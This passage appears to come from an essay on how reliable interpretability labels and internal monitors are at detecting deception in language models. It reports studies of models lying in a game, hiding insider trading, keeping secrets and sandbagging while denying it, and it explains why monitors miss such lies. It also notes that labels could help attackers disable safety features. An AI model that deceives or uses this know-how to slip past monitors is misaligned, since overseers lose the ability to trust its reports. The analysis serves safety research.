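Among the unflagged answers, 140 of 9,842 are deceptive, or 1.4%. In general, if a fraction $b$ of answers are deceptive, and the monitor flags a fraction $s$ of those and a fraction $f$ of the others, the deceptive fraction of unflagged answers is

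$$\frac{b(1-s)}{b(1-s) + (1-b)(1-f)}.$$

A reader who believed the monitor caught 95% of deceptive answers would put $s = 0.95$ into this formula and get 0.1%. The true rate is about 14 times higher. Without a monitor the rate would be 2%, so the absence of a flag is only slightly reassuring.

The number of flags won't expose the mistake. In practice the reader doesn't know how many answers are deceptive and has to estimate the number $D$ from the 158 flags. With the assumed catch rate,

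$$0.95D + 0.01(10{,}000 - D) = 158,$$

which gives $D \approx 62$. The reader would conclude that about 62 answers were deceptive and that only three of them escaped, when in fact 140 did. A worse monitor would produce fewer flags and make the model look even more honest.

Checking a random sample of unflagged answers would reveal deception that the monitor missed. A sample of 500 would contain about seven deceptive answers, compared with an average of 0.5 if the monitor caught 95% of deceptive answers. But this check requires another way to recognize deception, such as giving the model facts in advance and comparing its answers with them.

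Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, writes that interpretability can demonstrate that a model is misaligned, "but failure to do so tells us little" (quoted in Henry, 2026, *Whatever the Odds*).

### Features named for deception

In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) got models to lie and checked whether features labeled for deception were active. They adapted Secret Hitler, a party game in which a hidden minority tries to get its leader elected. The model receives a prewritten transcript of five rounds and joins in the sixth as the hidden leader, now a candidate for president. Other players demand to know its party. The rules forbid lying in speeches, but nobody enforces them, and a new president can pardon offenders. The model may win by lying but will probably lose if it tells the truth.

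All 38 models lied at least once, but this criterion is easy to meet. Each model had between 2 and 30 trials, and Grok 3 met it by lying in only 2 of 10. DeLeeuw and colleagues also acknowledge that the results don't show that models lie spontaneously, because the prompt tells the model to play "ruthlessly to win". This limitation matters less for testing the labels, which only requires clear examples of lying.

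To test the labels, they used Gemma Scope, a public collection of sparse autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models whose features have automatically written labels. Four features were inactive in most of the lies:

- "deception and betrayal"
- "falsehoods in political speech"
- "deception and manipulation"
- "misinformation in news contexts"

Only a feature labeled for secrecy in interactions was reliably active. The four were also inactive on selected examples from an earlier experiment, in which GPT-4 acted as a stock trader and hid its insider trading from its managers. But in those examples Gemma was reading another model's lies, so its features needn't resemble those of a model that is lying.

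The paper doesn't give activation rates for any of the features or compare the lies with truthful answers from the same game. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether the secrecy feature responds to lying or just to a game about secrets. An appendix also describes two of the four inactive features as "consistently flagged". The phrase may refer to the keyword search that found them, but it leaves some doubt about how inactive they were.

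DeLeeuw and colleagues also tried to control lying by adjusting more than 100 labeled features of Llama 3.3 70B, supplied by the company Goodfire. In this version of the game, the parties were Snails and Slugs. The leader of the Slugs claimed to be a Snail both when the feature labeled "tactical deception and misdirection methods" was at its lowest setting and when it was at its highest. Suppressing a feature for bananas did stop the model from mentioning bananas, so the tool itself worked.

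There were a few exceptions. Suppressing three features at once sometimes prevented the lie but left the model barely coherent. Maximizing a feature for "articles and linking words in formal declarations" produced guilty confessions, an effect that would have been hard to predict from its label. A feature labeled for people who fall for trickery could make the model lie when it otherwise would not have.

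In a separate experiment, DeLeeuw and colleagues ignored the labels and gave a Llama model 149 prompts that invited it to trade on inside information. Overall feature activity differed visibly between answers that made the trade and answers that refused. The features that differed most had labels such as "securities market regulation", and none of the four they listed was named for deception. But making a trade isn't the same as lying about it, and the features may only reflect the difference between text about trading and text about refusing.

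#### Contrary results

No one seems to have directly replicated the activation result, but two later studies changed model behavior by adjusting features named for deception or secrecy.

Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025), in *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, used the same Llama model, and one of their features had the same "tactical deception" label. They tested the model on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. It scored 0.44 with the deception features suppressed and 0.20 with them amplified, so the features clearly affect its answers. They adjusted several features together, while DeLeeuw and colleagues seem to have adjusted them mostly one at a time, which could explain part of the difference in results. The studies also tested different behaviors, since repeating a misconception is not the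 same as lying to win a game.

Berg and colleagues' main result is that suppressing these features made the model much more likely to claim that it was conscious. This suggests that the model's usual denials are dishonest only if the features control deception, rather than something else, such as how readily the model agrees with a suggestion. Berg and colleagues tried to settle this with the TruthfulQA test, but a more agreeable or more cautious model could also score differently on it.

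Lim, Leow and Chia (2026), in *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models*, report stronger control over a small model, Qwen3-4B. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts a layer's output from its input instead of rebuilding the same activations. The researchers gave the model a secret word, told it to keep it hidden, and then had a user ask for it. Suppressing ten features made the model reveal the word every time it would otherwise have withheld it. Suppressing only two of the ten, labeled for secrets and for obscuring information, had the same effect, while suppressing pairs of the other eight revealed the word in 46% of these cases on average.

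In this study, however, "deception" means following an instruction to keep a secret. A model that reveals the word has become less obedient or less discreet, but not necessarily more honest. Amplifying the ten features also made the model reveal the word in half the cases where it had withheld it, the opposite of what their labels suggest. Lim and colleagues had selected the features partly because adjusting them changed the model's answers, which guaranteed some success.

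In both this study and *The Secret Agenda*, features named for secrecy were more closely tied to the behavior than one would expect from the word "deception". This may be because both tasks involved keeping secrets.

Other work suggests that models contain information about deception even where the labels fail to locate it. Researchers can train a probe, a simple classifier that reads internal activations, on examples of honest and deceptive answers. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) compared probes on Gemma 2's hidden states with probes on its sparse autoencoder features, and the feature probes did about as well or slightly worse. *Telling FIBS* (2026) reports that probes can detect deception that a model never puts into words. A trained probe combines many features and doesn't need their labels, so its success isn't evidence that any one label is correct.

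### Removing the part but not the trait

Suppose the developer in the monitor example ablates the part of the model labeled "deception". The monitor reads only that part, so it no longer flags anything. The model may still give all 200 deceptive answers, because other experts can often make up for a missing one and the part may never have caused the lies.

Testing the model's behavior after the ablation is better, but it can also mislead. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined public models that developers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. The model answers fewer questions correctly, as intended, but someone else may still be able to recover much of what it learned.

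An intervention can also make a model lie less by damaging it. *Before Agent Tells The Lie* (2026) describes pushing a model's activations toward honesty. Honest outcomes were most common at a strength of 2.0. Raising the strength to 2.5 further reduced dishonest outcomes, but it made so many more outcomes invalid that honest ones also became less common. Someone who counted only lies would have wrongly chosen 2.5.

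### Keeping the part but not the value

Suppose a developer shrinks a sparse model by removing half of its experts, and keeps the one called "the honesty expert". That expert's weights don't change. But if the router used to select it for 20% of tokens when honesty was at stake and now selects it for 2%, it has much less influence. It may also have depended on experts that were removed, such as one that supplied the facts an honest answer would report.

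Further training can cause the same problem without removing anything. Shone and Dunlap find that fine-tuning reuses the functions that neurons acquired in pretraining, so a neuron can keep the same function while the model's behavior changes. For example, a neuron that tracks what a listener doesn't know might help the model explain things clearly before fine-tuning and manipulate people afterward. A label like "consideration for others" would then be wrong, at least after fine-tuning.

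To find out whether the value survived, the developer would have to repeat the behavioral tests for it on the new model, especially those where honesty has a drawback. Comparing the protected expert's weights before and after would only show that the protection worked.

### What imperfect labels are good for

The monitor that gave false assurance could still be useful for finding deceptive answers. Of the 158 answers it flagged, 60 (38%) are deceptive, compared with 2% of all answers, so a reviewer will find deception 19 times as often in flagged answers as in randomly chosen ones. The review becomes misleading only if someone treats the unflagged answers as safe.

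Debugging is similar. Suppose one of OLMoE's 1,024 experts causes a fault, and an engineer can identify it by ablating experts one at a time. Without labels, this takes about 512 tests on average. Suppose the labels suggest 20 candidates and the culprit is among them 60% of the time. The engineer then needs about 10 tests when the labels are right and 522 when they are wrong, for an average of

$$0.6 \times 10.5 + 0.4 \times 522.5 \approx 215.$$

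Labels that fail 40% of the time would still save more than half of the work. They can also help with pruning by suggesting which experts a code-writing model could do without. In both cases, a separate test shows whether the suggestion was right, so a bad label wastes time but doesn't create false confidence.

Shone and Dunlap provide some evidence for this kind of use. They chose neurons using automated descriptions, the passages that activated each neuron most, and estimates of its contribution to the output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviors in fine-tuned models. Herbst and colleagues hope that expert labels will make auditing and debugging easier, but they point out that the same labels could help an attacker find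 and disable the parts responsible for safe behavior.

Internal monitoring is becoming more necessary because models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, gives this as one reason Anthropic's interpretability team has moved toward immediate safety work. The company now runs production monitors based on tools that translate internal activity into text, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) describes the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques as poorly understood.

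### What a label should report

A label is safer to use when the evidence for it stays attached. For the invented part labeled "deception", the entry on the dashboard could look like this:

| | Entry |
|---|---|
| Source | A language model wrote the label from the 20 passages where the part was most active |
| Tests passed | Fits 10 of 10 further passages from the same dataset, and 1 of 10 from other parts |
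| Tests not done | Ablation, controlled wording, other datasets, behavior after further training |
| Error rates | Misses 70% of deceptive answers and flags 1% of the others |
| Scope | One version of one model, answering short questions in English |

The row for missing tests matters because a reader can't otherwise distinguish a test that the label failed from one that nobody ran.

Error rates should be reported with their sample sizes. If the monitor flagged 60 of 200 known lies, its true catch rate is probably between 24% and 36%. If it flagged 3 of 10, the rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Error rates also vary with context, so a figure from a single context can give the wrong impression of how well a monitor works. *Telling FIBS* describes a probe applied to a model trained to deliberately do badly on mathematics questions and to deny it. The probe's score for separating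 lies from honest denials (where 50% is chance) rose from 63% to 93% when the conversation already contained an example of the hidden behavior.

The scope should include what the label's word meant during testing. For DeLeeuw and colleagues, deception was a false claim about a role in a game, and for Lim and colleagues it was keeping a secret when told to. *Cyclic Ablation* (2025) uses the word for false answers to prompts that ask for them. A monitor that worked perfectly on any one of these could miss the others, as well as an AI agent that falsely tells its user it ran a test.

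*Before Agent Tells The Lie* describes its signals as predictors of deceptive behavior, not as direct evidence of deceptive intent, and notes that its tests covered only one family of models in controlled settings. A similarly careful label might be "predicts false reports in this model's test tasks". It is longer than "deception", but an executive who read it would know to ask about other tasks.
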